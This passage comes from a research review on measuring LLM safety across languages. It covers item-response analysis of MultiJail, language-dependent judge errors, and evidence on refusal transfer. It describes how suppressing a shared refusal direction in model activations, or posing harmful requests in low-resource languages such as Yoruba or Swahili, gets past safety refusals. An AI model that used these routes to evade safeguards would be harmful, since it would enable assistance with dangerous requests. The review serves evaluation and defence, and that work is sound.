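Anchor items remove this ambiguity. An anchor is an item that the analyst assumes is equally hard for every group, so any difference in its results between groups must come from the test-takers. But choosing anchors is circular, because finding items without DIF requires a common scale, which must itself be built from items without DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that even one bad anchor can make the results misleading. Anchors chosen from the same data aren't guaranteed to be free of DIF, and later tests may produce more false positives than intended.

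An analyst can assume sparsity, meaning that most items have no differential item functioning (DIF), and fit a statistical model that pushes small shifts to zero and keeps the large ones. This is reasonable if only a few prompts are badly translated. It does not help if translators made every prompt slightly more formal, or if the judge is lenient on every response in a language. Such a shared error would appear as a difference in safety, because DIF analysis can only find prompts that are out of line with the others in a language.

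### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

Zhang and colleagues applied these ideas to MultiJail. They used item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many school exams, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Their equation for the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

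The function σ converts log-odds into a probability.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's general safety |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is in English |
| γL | How much harder the language makes all prompts |
| τᵢL | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

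Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 2. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the model answers safely 98% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, τ = 1 and δ = 0, the rate falls to 73%. For a prompt with α = 0.5, the same change would lower the rate from 73% to 56%.

The term τ measures DIF, and Zhang and colleagues call it the cross-lingual safety gap. The equation alone can't separate all of these terms, because adding the same amount to γL and to every model's δⱼL leaves the result unchanged, as does moving an amount from γL into every prompt's τᵢL. Separating them also requires the anchors and assumptions about the likely size of each term.

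Zhang and colleagues ran each of MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages on 61 model configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million responses from 0 to 5. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe. One factor explained most of the variation in the responses, so a model that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse others. The evidence for a single factor was borderline on XSafety.

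### Zhang and colleagues' anchors

To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues first dropped prompts with safe response rates below 5% or above 95%, because such prompts carry little information. For each remaining prompt they calculated Lord's chi-square, a standard DIF statistic, between English and every other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. They allowed the anchors' τ to deviate slightly from zero. For the other 275 prompts they used a horseshoe prior, a form of the sparsity assumption that shrinks most values toward zero and lets a few stay large.

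They turned to this method because a traditional one, which removes suspect items round by round, left no anchors. Few if any prompts behaved the same way in all ten languages, so the 40 anchors are only the least variable prompts available. A separate check, which did not rely on their equation, compared how sharply each prompt separated models in English and in each of the other nine languages. On average, an anchor differed from English in 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

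They also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table gives the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | Harder and easier equally often | Mix estimated from MultiJail | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27% | 60% |

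The method works well when translation makes some prompts harder and others easier. When half the prompts shift in the same direction, the method does worse than picking anchors at random, because the shifted prompts start to look normal. The mix estimated from MultiJail falls between these extremes, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the anchors. Translation could easily shift most prompts in one direction, for example if translators habitually soften crude language.

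### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok had the largest gaps, answering unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For Grok models that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

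Low rates in Bengali could simply mean that Grok did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check for signs of this and found them in 2.2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages. Excluding those responses changed each language's rate by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least 6 points worse. Using English as the reference language also made little difference. With each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

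The reversal also appeared on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. Eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety, and eight Grok configurations showed it only on MultiJail, so a given model's weakest language can depend on the prompts.

The MultiJail prompts were originally in English, so translation might have weakened them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. All the models received the same translations, yet Grok and GPT had opposite patterns. This is a good argument against translation as the main cause, but translation could still have had a smaller effect on all the models. Such an effect could push a model with nearly equal rates into the group that is least safe in English, though Grok's ten-point difference seems too large for that.

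### Translation quality and the prompt-specific gap

Translation quality explains little of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures and found a correlation with τ of about −0.10, so these scores explain about 1% of the variation (the correlation squared). Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translated prompts, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ.

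But a few bad translations had large effects. Severe mistranslations accounted for six of the 50 most extreme values of τ in the rated languages, when about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and the judge labeled 57% of the responses unsafe. Some of those may have been harmless answers to a harmless question. Overall, the native speakers who rated the translations found noticeable problems in 11% of them, even though native speakers had also translated the dataset.

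Good translations could also produce large gaps. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and thought that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or came across differently in it. The largest gaps tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical crimes.

The 1% suggests that translation errors rarely explain why one prompt stands out within a language, but translation could still have a large effect on a language's overall rate. This is because τ covers only differences between prompts within a language. If translation made all the Thai prompts milder, the effect would go into γ or δ and leave τ unchanged. The automatic measures are also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.09 with native speakers' ratings in Chinese and 0.29 in Bengali, so any relationship measured with them would look weaker than it is.

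### What the held-out-language result measures

Zhang and colleagues also left out each language in turn, fitted their model on the rest, and used it to predict which responses in the omitted language were safe. The average AUC was 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares this test with one in which they left out a random fifth of the data instead of a language.

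| Predictor | AUC, whole language removed | AUC, random fifth removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate for the language | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| Average rate for the model | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Average rate for the prompt in that language | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Full equation without τ | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| Full equation | 0.875 | 0.939 |

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so 0.875 does not show that the equation can predict how safe models are in a new language. Dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, so an equation could predict an average unsafe response rate of 3% in a language where the true rate is 30% and still get an AUC of 0.875.

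Without responses in the removed language, the data can't determine γ, δ or τ for it, so including τ makes no difference. The accuracy in the table comes from the remaining terms, which describe the models and prompts and are estimated from the other nine languages. Knowing only which model gave a response already yields 0.701, and the rest of the gain must come mainly from knowing which prompts are hard. The result therefore shows how well the equation ranks prompts and models, but not the new language's overall level.

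The simpler predictors are also somewhat weak baselines. Two of them were bound to score 0.500 because they rely on past results in the removed language. A fairer baseline would have been each prompt's average rate in the other nine languages, perhaps combined with the model's average, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it.

A stable ranking still helps testers choose prompts for a new language. They can start with prompts that models sometimes answer unsafely in other languages, rather than those that nearly every model refuses. A few dozen such prompts would probably give a first estimate of the safety level in the new language.

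### Which item parameters survive translation

The equation uses the same αᵢ for a prompt in every language. This in effect assumes metric invariance, because α serves as the loading. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) examined this kind of assumption for capability tests. The researchers gave about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. They then estimated each question's properties separately in each language.

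Kendall's W measured how similar the question rankings were across languages. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Property of a question | Mathematics | General knowledge, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Chance of a correct guess | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (α) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Difficulty was the most consistent across translations, and discrimination was barely consistent at all. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and compared discrimination estimates within a language, the correlation was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 between languages. Noise is therefore not the main reason for the low agreement between languages.

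Even the difficulty of individual questions often changed between languages. Relative to English, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF), and in Swahili the share of knowledge questions reached 69%. The average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. A stable difficulty ranking can hide such shifts. Science and medical questions kept their difficulty ranks better than the others, yet questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%.

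Dhar and colleagues used the questions with the most stable ranks as anchors, so their DIF rates depend on a choice much like the one Zhang and colleagues made. Refusing a request is also different from solving a problem, so the results may not apply to safety tests. Still, there is moderate support for assuming that a prompt that is hard in English will also be hard in Tamil, but not for assuming that it will separate safe models from unsafe ones equally sharply in both languages. The check on Zhang and colleagues' own anchors gives another reason to doubt the second assumption.

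Rankings of models transferred between languages better than the properties of individual questions did. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions by their difficulty in one language. For models not used in the selection, scores on that half in another language ranked them much as the full test did, with a median correlation of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge.

### Conditions for comparing two rates

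In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about safety. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of a true probability, which depends on what counts as a harmful answer, which requests matter and under what conditions the requests arrive. A comparison is sound if the two true probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the measured rates estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

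Safety scores can mean different things if studies count failures differently. Some studies run each prompt once, while others run it many times and count a failure if any answer is harmful. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer will produce at least one in 392 runs 98% of the time. Few people would count failures differently for two languages in the same test, but they might well compare rates from two studies that used different counting rules.

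Using the same rule in every language does not always solve this. Suppose that in one language 5% of prompts always get an unsafe answer and the rest never do, while in another every prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe answer each time it is run. If the tester runs each prompt once, both languages have a rate of 5%. If the tester runs each prompt ten times and counts those with at least one unsafe answer, the rates are 5% and 40%. The concern is realistic because Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages. The tester has to decide whether the claim is about a single request or about a user who keeps trying.

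How well a score measures safety depends partly on the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a well-known study and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate the developer's policy. MultiJail has a milder form of this problem, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. If translation adds or removes a harmless reading, the two versions of a prompt no longer test the same behavior.

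### Judge errors that differ by language

The judge is the other threat to validity. Let r be the true unsafe response rate. Let TPR be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r)

Suppose the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% in two languages but catches far fewer unsafe answers in one of them.

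| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe response rate | 5% | 10% |
| Unsafe answers that the judge catches | 95% | 60% |
| Measured unsafe response rate | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Share of all labels that are correct | 98.8% | 95.1% |

The model is twice as likely to answer unsafely in the second language, but the measured rates make the languages look almost equally safe. If the judge caught fewer than 48% of unsafe answers in the second language, that language would appear safer than the first. Testers who report only the judge's overall accuracy or agreement can miss this error, because most answers are safe and the judge labels those correctly.

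When a model rarely gives unsafe answers, as is true of many recent models, the judge's false alarms affect the score more than the unsafe answers it misses. Suppose 0.1% of answers are unsafe in each of two languages and the judge catches 95% of them in both, but its false-alarm rate is 1% in one language and 3% in the other. The measured rates would be 1.1% and 3.1%, a roughly threefold gap even though the model is equally safe in both languages.

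A tester who knows both error rates can correct the measurement:

r = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second language in the table, this is (6.9 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 10%. Estimating TPR is the hard part, because people have to label enough unsafe answers in that language. To estimate a TPR near 60% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 90 unsafe answers. If one answer in ten is unsafe, that requires a random sample of about 900 answers.

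Few tests come close to this. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 30 responses in each language, probably including only a few unsafe ones. They also compared GPT-5.2's judgments of 9,450 responses with those of judges from Anthropic and Google. Kappa agreement among the three was 0.78 in English and ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. The choice of judge also affected the measured rate of unsafe responses, which for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

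Training can reduce the differences between languages. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained small models to score the general quality of answers. For judges trained on English data, the average correlation with the reference scores was 0.84 in English but only 0.66 in Spanish and 0.64 in Basque. With training data in all three languages, the figures were 0.79, 0.79 and 0.77. The judges also did better with scoring instructions in English than with translated ones. These results do not cover safety labels, but they suggest a tester should check a judge in each language, even a widely spoken one like Spanish.

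### Objection: a few dozen related models are not a population

Item response theory was built for exams that large numbers of people take. Zhang and colleagues applied it to only 61 model configurations, most of them near-duplicates. The configurations come from 16 base models, each run with up to four settings that control how random its answers are. Two configurations of the same model differed in estimated safety by 0.04 on average, while configurations of different models differed by 0.47, even when their unsafe response rates were similar.

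The base models are also related. Six are versions of Gemini, including two previews of other models in the set, and four are versions of Grok. Models in a family share training data and safety methods, so the number of independent test-takers may be closer to five than to 61. Zhang and colleagues used these 61 test-takers to estimate 2,475 values of τ for the non-anchor prompts. More runs make each value more precise for these models, but they can't show whether the same prompts would be hard for a new model.

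Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per base model and got nearly the same results, with English the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. This rules out the duplicates as the source of their findings, but 16 models may still be too few. Dhar and colleagues split their models into two halves of 51, and the halves still agreed only moderately on discrimination.

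The most relevant evidence comes from removing a whole family of models and predicting its responses from the other four. The equation's AUC was 0.834, slightly lower than the 0.863 achieved by using each prompt's average rate in the same language. So a prompt's difficulty in a language carries over to a new family of models to a useful extent, but the equation adds nothing to that prediction.

The objection weakens any claim that these numbers are fixed properties of the prompts. It matters less when the numbers are used to describe current models or to find suspicious translations. Testing models even has one advantage over testing people, because the same model can take the test in every language, while a psychologist usually has to compare different people. But a model's safety can differ between languages, so using the same models does not guarantee equal ability, and anchors are still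 needed.

### What to assume for a language with no data

The best-supported assumption about an untested language is that prompts and models will rank in roughly the same order as in the tested languages. Prompts that models often answer unsafely in the tested languages will probably be among the harder ones to answer safely in the new language, and safer models will tend to stay safer. The evidence comes from English prompts translated into ten languages, none of them in Joshi and colleagues' class 0, so it is weaker for languages that models barely understand.

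There is no comparable basis for assuming a particular level of safety in an untested language. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the language effect γ reached about 0.7 in some languages. At the average α of 2.7, a shift of that size multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer to an average prompt by almost 7, which would raise a 4% chance to 22%. An untested language could have an even larger effect, and the prediction interval for γ would be based on nine languages that were not chosen at random.

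A model may also be either safer or less safe in another language than in English. Claude and GPT models tended to be less safe in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models tended to be safer. A tester might expect a model to follow its family's pattern in a new language, but can't assume that English is the safest language for every model.

The assumption that translations and judges work equally well in the new language needs evidence from that language. A tester who has machine-translated the prompts and collected responses, but has no labels from native speakers, can still use the formula for judge errors to estimate a range for the true unsafe rate. For example, if the measured unsafe rate is 6.9%, the judge's false-alarm rate is 1%, and the judge catches between 50% and 95% of unsafe answers, the true rate is between 6.3% and 12%. This range doesn't account for translation errors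 or sampling noise.

Some conclusions don't require scores to be comparable across languages. If a native speaker confirms that a request is harmful and that the model helped with it, the failure is real regardless of how scores in other languages were measured. To show that the failure rate in one language is below a fixed limit, a tester needs valid prompts and a reliable judge only in that language. Scores must be comparable when the tester ranks languages, averages their rates or uses those rates to predict the rate in another language.

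## Evidence that safety behavior carries over between languages

A tester could estimate how safe a model is in an untested language if refusals in every language came from one shared mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger than the uneven results so far might suggest. Models represent the meaning of a request in much the same way whatever its language, and researchers have found a single internal signal that controls refusals in many languages. Safety training in three or four languages lowers the rate of unsafe responses in others, and several leading models are now about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource languages. So a model's refusals should work in any language it understands.

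The individual steps have good support, but the conclusion is less certain because most experiments cover languages that models understand fairly well, and developers may have trained for commonly tested languages.

### Shared representations

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through several dozen layers that each update them. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and check which requests lie close together. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, did this for the same requests in several languages, using the silhouette score:

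s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a request's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores near 1 mean compact, well-separated groups, and scores near 0 mean overlapping ones. Yang and colleagues grouped the requests by language and then, separately, by meaning, with all translations of a request in one group. The requests clustered mainly by language in the early and late layers and mainly by meaning in the middle layers. The layer where meaning dominates most, which the team calls the semantic bottleneck, was 44% to 68% of the way through each of seven models.

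If a harmful request produces similar activations in the model's middle layers in English and Swahili, training that links those activations to a refusal should work in both languages. But training could instead link refusals to the wording of the training requests, as with the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) provides some evidence that safe behavior in lower-resource languages depends on parts of the model they share with high-resource languages. It traces the pathways through a model's layers on which safe behavior depends. Safety was higher to begin with in lower-resource languages that shared more of these pathways with a high-resource language, and it fell more in those languages when the researchers disabled the pathways.

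### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from XSafety's, looked directly for the shared mechanism. The researchers machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 languages, translated the models' responses back into English, and used a classifier to label each response as a refusal or as compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with.

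| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
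| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The researchers next averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. When they suppressed the English refusal direction, compliance rose sharply in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the languages where the models had refused reliably. Strengthening the direction cut compliance to near zero in most languages. Because the researchers changed the direction and observed the behavior change, this is causal evidence, and probably the best support for a mechanism that many languages share.

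Wang and colleagues use "universal" to cover only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably, and they do not count Yoruba as one. Strengthening the English refusal direction in Gemma roughly halved compliance in Yoruba, to 28%, but eliminated it in most other languages. The team also calculated each language's direction only from harmful requests that the model was already inclined to refuse. The experiments therefore show that refusals work similarly across languages when they occur, but not that they occur equally often.

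To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm and then act on what it detected. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the requests it detects as harmful in every language. If it detects 99% of harmful requests in Italian and 40% in another language, it will refuse 97% of them in Italian and 39% in the other language, even though the refusal mechanism is the same.

Wang and colleagues found signs that the weakness lies in the first step. In Llama, the silhouette score for the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. This score does not fully explain compliance, however. It was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Some of the Yoruba compliance rate may come from poor translations, or from confused answers that the classifier counted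 as compliance because it had only two labels.

The team warns that its findings may not hold for languages with extremely little training data. A later study tested refusal directions in Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian.

### Training in some languages and testing in others

In 2024 Li and colleagues reported that training models on English preference data (pairs of answers marked better and worse) also made them less toxic in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites similar results for refusals but calls the effect in low-resource languages "heavily disputed". Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that the gains occur mainly in languages with plenty of pretraining text.

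Researchers can test this by leaving some languages out of safety training. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in all ten MultiJail languages. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with their own method, LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), which adds a small classifier at the semantic bottleneck to recognize harmful requests. When the classifier detects one, LASA gives the model a written reminder to refuse in the user's language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on MultiJail.

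| Language | Llama 3.1 8B before | Fine-tuned | LASA | Qwen2.5 7B before | Fine-tuned | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | 13 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese (trained) | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean (trained) | 37 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Italian | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Vietnamese | 14 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Arabic | 11 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Thai | 17 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
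| Javanese | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Bengali | 39 | 16 | 5 | 27 | 13 | 5 |
| Swahili | 46 | 38 | 8 | 56 | 51 | 13 |

Ordinary fine-tuning carried over well to Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, partly to Bengali, and hardly at all to Swahili. Testing only the first four languages would have suggested that transfer was nearly complete. LASA closed most of the remaining gap. Moving the classifier from the bottleneck to Llama's final layer raised the average rate over two tests from 2.8% to 8.0%, which supports the idea that the shared middle layers make transfer possible.

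The rates seem to come from only about 100 prompts per language. The LLM judge could label responses only as safe or unsafe, so an incoherent answer with no harmful content counted as safe. In a check of 200 responses, the judge's labels were 96.5% accurate overall but only 80% accurate in Swahili. LASA also did less well on a second set of prompts, translated from HarmBench. On those prompts, 16% of Llama's Swahili responses and 25% of Qwen's were still unsafe.

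In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models without any example answers, using two copies of the same model as teacher and student. The teacher received each harmful request in both English and another language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the other language. The student received only the version in the other language, and training moved its word probabilities toward the teacher's. The requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The results below are the percentages of responses on MultiJail that were unsafe or invalid, for one of the method's two versions.

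| Language | Qwen3 8B before | After | Llama 3 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (trained) | 12.7 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Bengali (trained) | 22.2 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 |
| Italian | 14.0 | 1.6 | 22.5 | 2.9 |
| Vietnamese | 10.5 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Korean | 13.3 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Thai | 9.5 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Javanese | 19.7 | 17.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |
| Swahili | 94.9 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 6.0 |

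Counting invalid answers as unsafe greatly raises Qwen3's unsafe rate in Swahili. The rate after training was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid answers and 6.7 were unsafe ones. LASA's judge would probably have given a figure closer to 6.7%, so the two papers' Swahili results are not comparable. Llama 3 gave a negligible number of invalid answers, so the drop in its unsafe rate from 69.5% to 6.0% in an unseen language is strong evidence of transfer.

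The training method again mattered a lot. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same four languages lowered Llama 3's rate in Swahili only to 50.8% and raised Qwen3's rate in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%. A tester who doesn't know how a developer trained a model therefore can't assume that its safety training carried over as well as in the best of these experiments.

### Small gaps in recent models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models, most from 2025 or later. For each model, they subtracted the unsafe response rate in high-resource languages, here including English, from the rate in the low-resource languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A positive gap means the model is less safe in the low-resource languages.

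| Developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 −0.2, o4-mini −0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 −0.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro +2.8, Gemma 2 9B +0.7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 −1.1, Llama 3.1 8B +17.4 |
| Chinese developers | DeepSeek V3.2 −0.1, Qwen 3 −1.5, Kimi K2 −1.5 |
| Others | Mistral Large 3 +8.8, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B +9.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gap between low- and high-resource languages was within one point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is larger. Even so, gaps have shrunk considerably since 2023, when GPT-4's was 6.6 points and ChatGPT's was 10.6.

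Over all 13 models, the unsafe response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. The paper calls this difference statistically insignificant (p = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 57,000 responses in the two tiers. If those were independent, 2.3 points would be about six standard errors. Most of the difference comes from three models, and the median gap across models is −0.1 points. The gap has therefore nearly closed for many models, but not all.

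*AIR-BENCH Live* also found small differences, but it offers less support for extrapolation. Its languages other than English are Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, which all have abundant text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so those scores don't show whether the models' own refusals carry over. A filter is a separate system and could also work less well in some languages.

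### Harder prompts can change the gap

When a model refuses almost everything, the gap between languages can be small in percentage points even if the relative difference is large. Suppose the odds of an unsafe answer are three times as high in one language as in English. If the English rate is 0.2%, the rate in the other language is 0.6%, a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. On harder prompts with an English rate of 20%, the same threefold difference in odds gives a rate of 43%, a gap of 23 points.

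The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* shows that the direction of a gap between languages can also differ from model to model. Lee and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and sensitive information, and gave them to 14 models in English and Korean. With short, direct requests, the five closed models complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average, while the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. The average difference across all 14 models was less than one point, which hid both patterns.

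Both the closed and the open models were safer in Korean than in English when given elaborate prompts designed to defeat safeguards. On a severity-weighted harm score from 0 to 100, the closed models scored 4.0 points lower in Korean and the open models 13.7 points lower. One likely reason is that the prompt writers had refined their prompts against models built mainly around English, and the refinements lost some of their effect in translation. The closed models were also more cautious in general in Korean, refusing 11.3% of harmless requests compared with 7.0% in English.

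A gap near zero on MultiJail may therefore not hold for harder prompts, even in the same languages.

### When developers train for the tested languages

Yang and colleagues' results also show that safety training in some languages can make them unrepresentative of others. Before safety training, Llama's unsafe response rate averaged 21.0% both in English, Chinese and Korean and in the other seven languages. After ordinary fine-tuning in those three languages, the rate averaged 1.7% there and 9.7% in the other seven. Testing only the training languages would have underestimated the rate in the others by a factor of almost six.

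Fine-tuning removed about 92% of unsafe responses in the training languages for both Llama and Qwen. In the unseen languages, it removed 54% for Llama and 35% for Qwen. Tests in the training languages alone can't show this difference, because their results would be the same whether the improvement carried over fully or not at all. Training for the tested languages means they are no longer exchangeable with the untested ones, even if they were originally a random sample.

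This could have happened with MultiJail, whose prompts and ten languages have been public since 2023. A developer could have trained on the prompts themselves or on other safety data in the same languages. Qin and colleagues openly trained on XSafety, another public test set, which shows that this happens but is not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on MultiJail. The small gaps in these companies' models could equally be the result of broad transfer or targeted training.

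New prompts in a familiar language can help rule out memorization. The closed models in *ROK-FORTRESS* were safer in Korean than in English on direct requests written for the study, so their safety in Korean does not seem to depend on having seen MultiJail's prompts. The models may still have had plenty of safety training in Korean.

Testing new languages gives more direct evidence. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports unsafe response rates for recent open models in two languages that are in MultiJail (Arabic and Bengali) and seven that are not (Albanian, Amharic, Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian and Bulgarian). The table gives averages in percent, with the range for the seven languages not in MultiJail.

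| Model | Arabic and Bengali | Seven languages outside MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.2 | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.6) |
| gpt-oss | 0.2 | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.4) |
| gemma-31B | 3.6 | 5.3 (3.7 to 10.3) |
| Llama-70B | 8.7 | 5.7 (2.5 to 9.6) |
| Olmo-32B | 19.5 | 15.1 (7.8 to 25.8) |

Three models were slightly safer in the MultiJail languages and two were less safe, so these languages have no consistent advantage. This is evidence against the idea that developers made models safe only in the languages of one well-known test, and the low rates for Qwen-27B and gpt-oss suggest that safety can extend well beyond those languages. But the comparison includes only two MultiJail languages, and developers may also have included some of the other seven languages in their safety training.

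It is therefore reasonable to expect refusals to carry over, at least in part, to a language that a model understands well. The evidence is much weaker for languages with little text. Even if MultiJail's three low-resource languages were a random sample and a model passed in all of them, it could still fail in up to 63% of low-resource languages, at 95% confidence.

Developers could make this evidence much stronger by publicly listing the languages in their safety training data. Outside testers could then choose languages not on the list and directly measure how much of the training carries over.

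## Languages in which safety behavior collapses

In some languages, models that refuse nearly all harmful requests in English refuse very few of them.

### Collapse, decline and deflection

A collapse here means that a model refuses far less often in a language than in English, and that harmful answers replace most of the missing refusals. In a gradual decline, the unsafe response rate rises by only a few points as languages become less well resourced. Deflection can also make refusals disappear, but the model then gives off-target answers that are mostly harmless. A tester who records only refusals can't tell a collapse from deflection.

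*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded unsafe answers, refusals and deflections separately. It tested models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba), and GPT-4.1 labeled each answer. The table gives percentages for plain requests. The African averages leave out Xhosa, for which some models have no results.

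| Model | Unsafe: English | Unsafe: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
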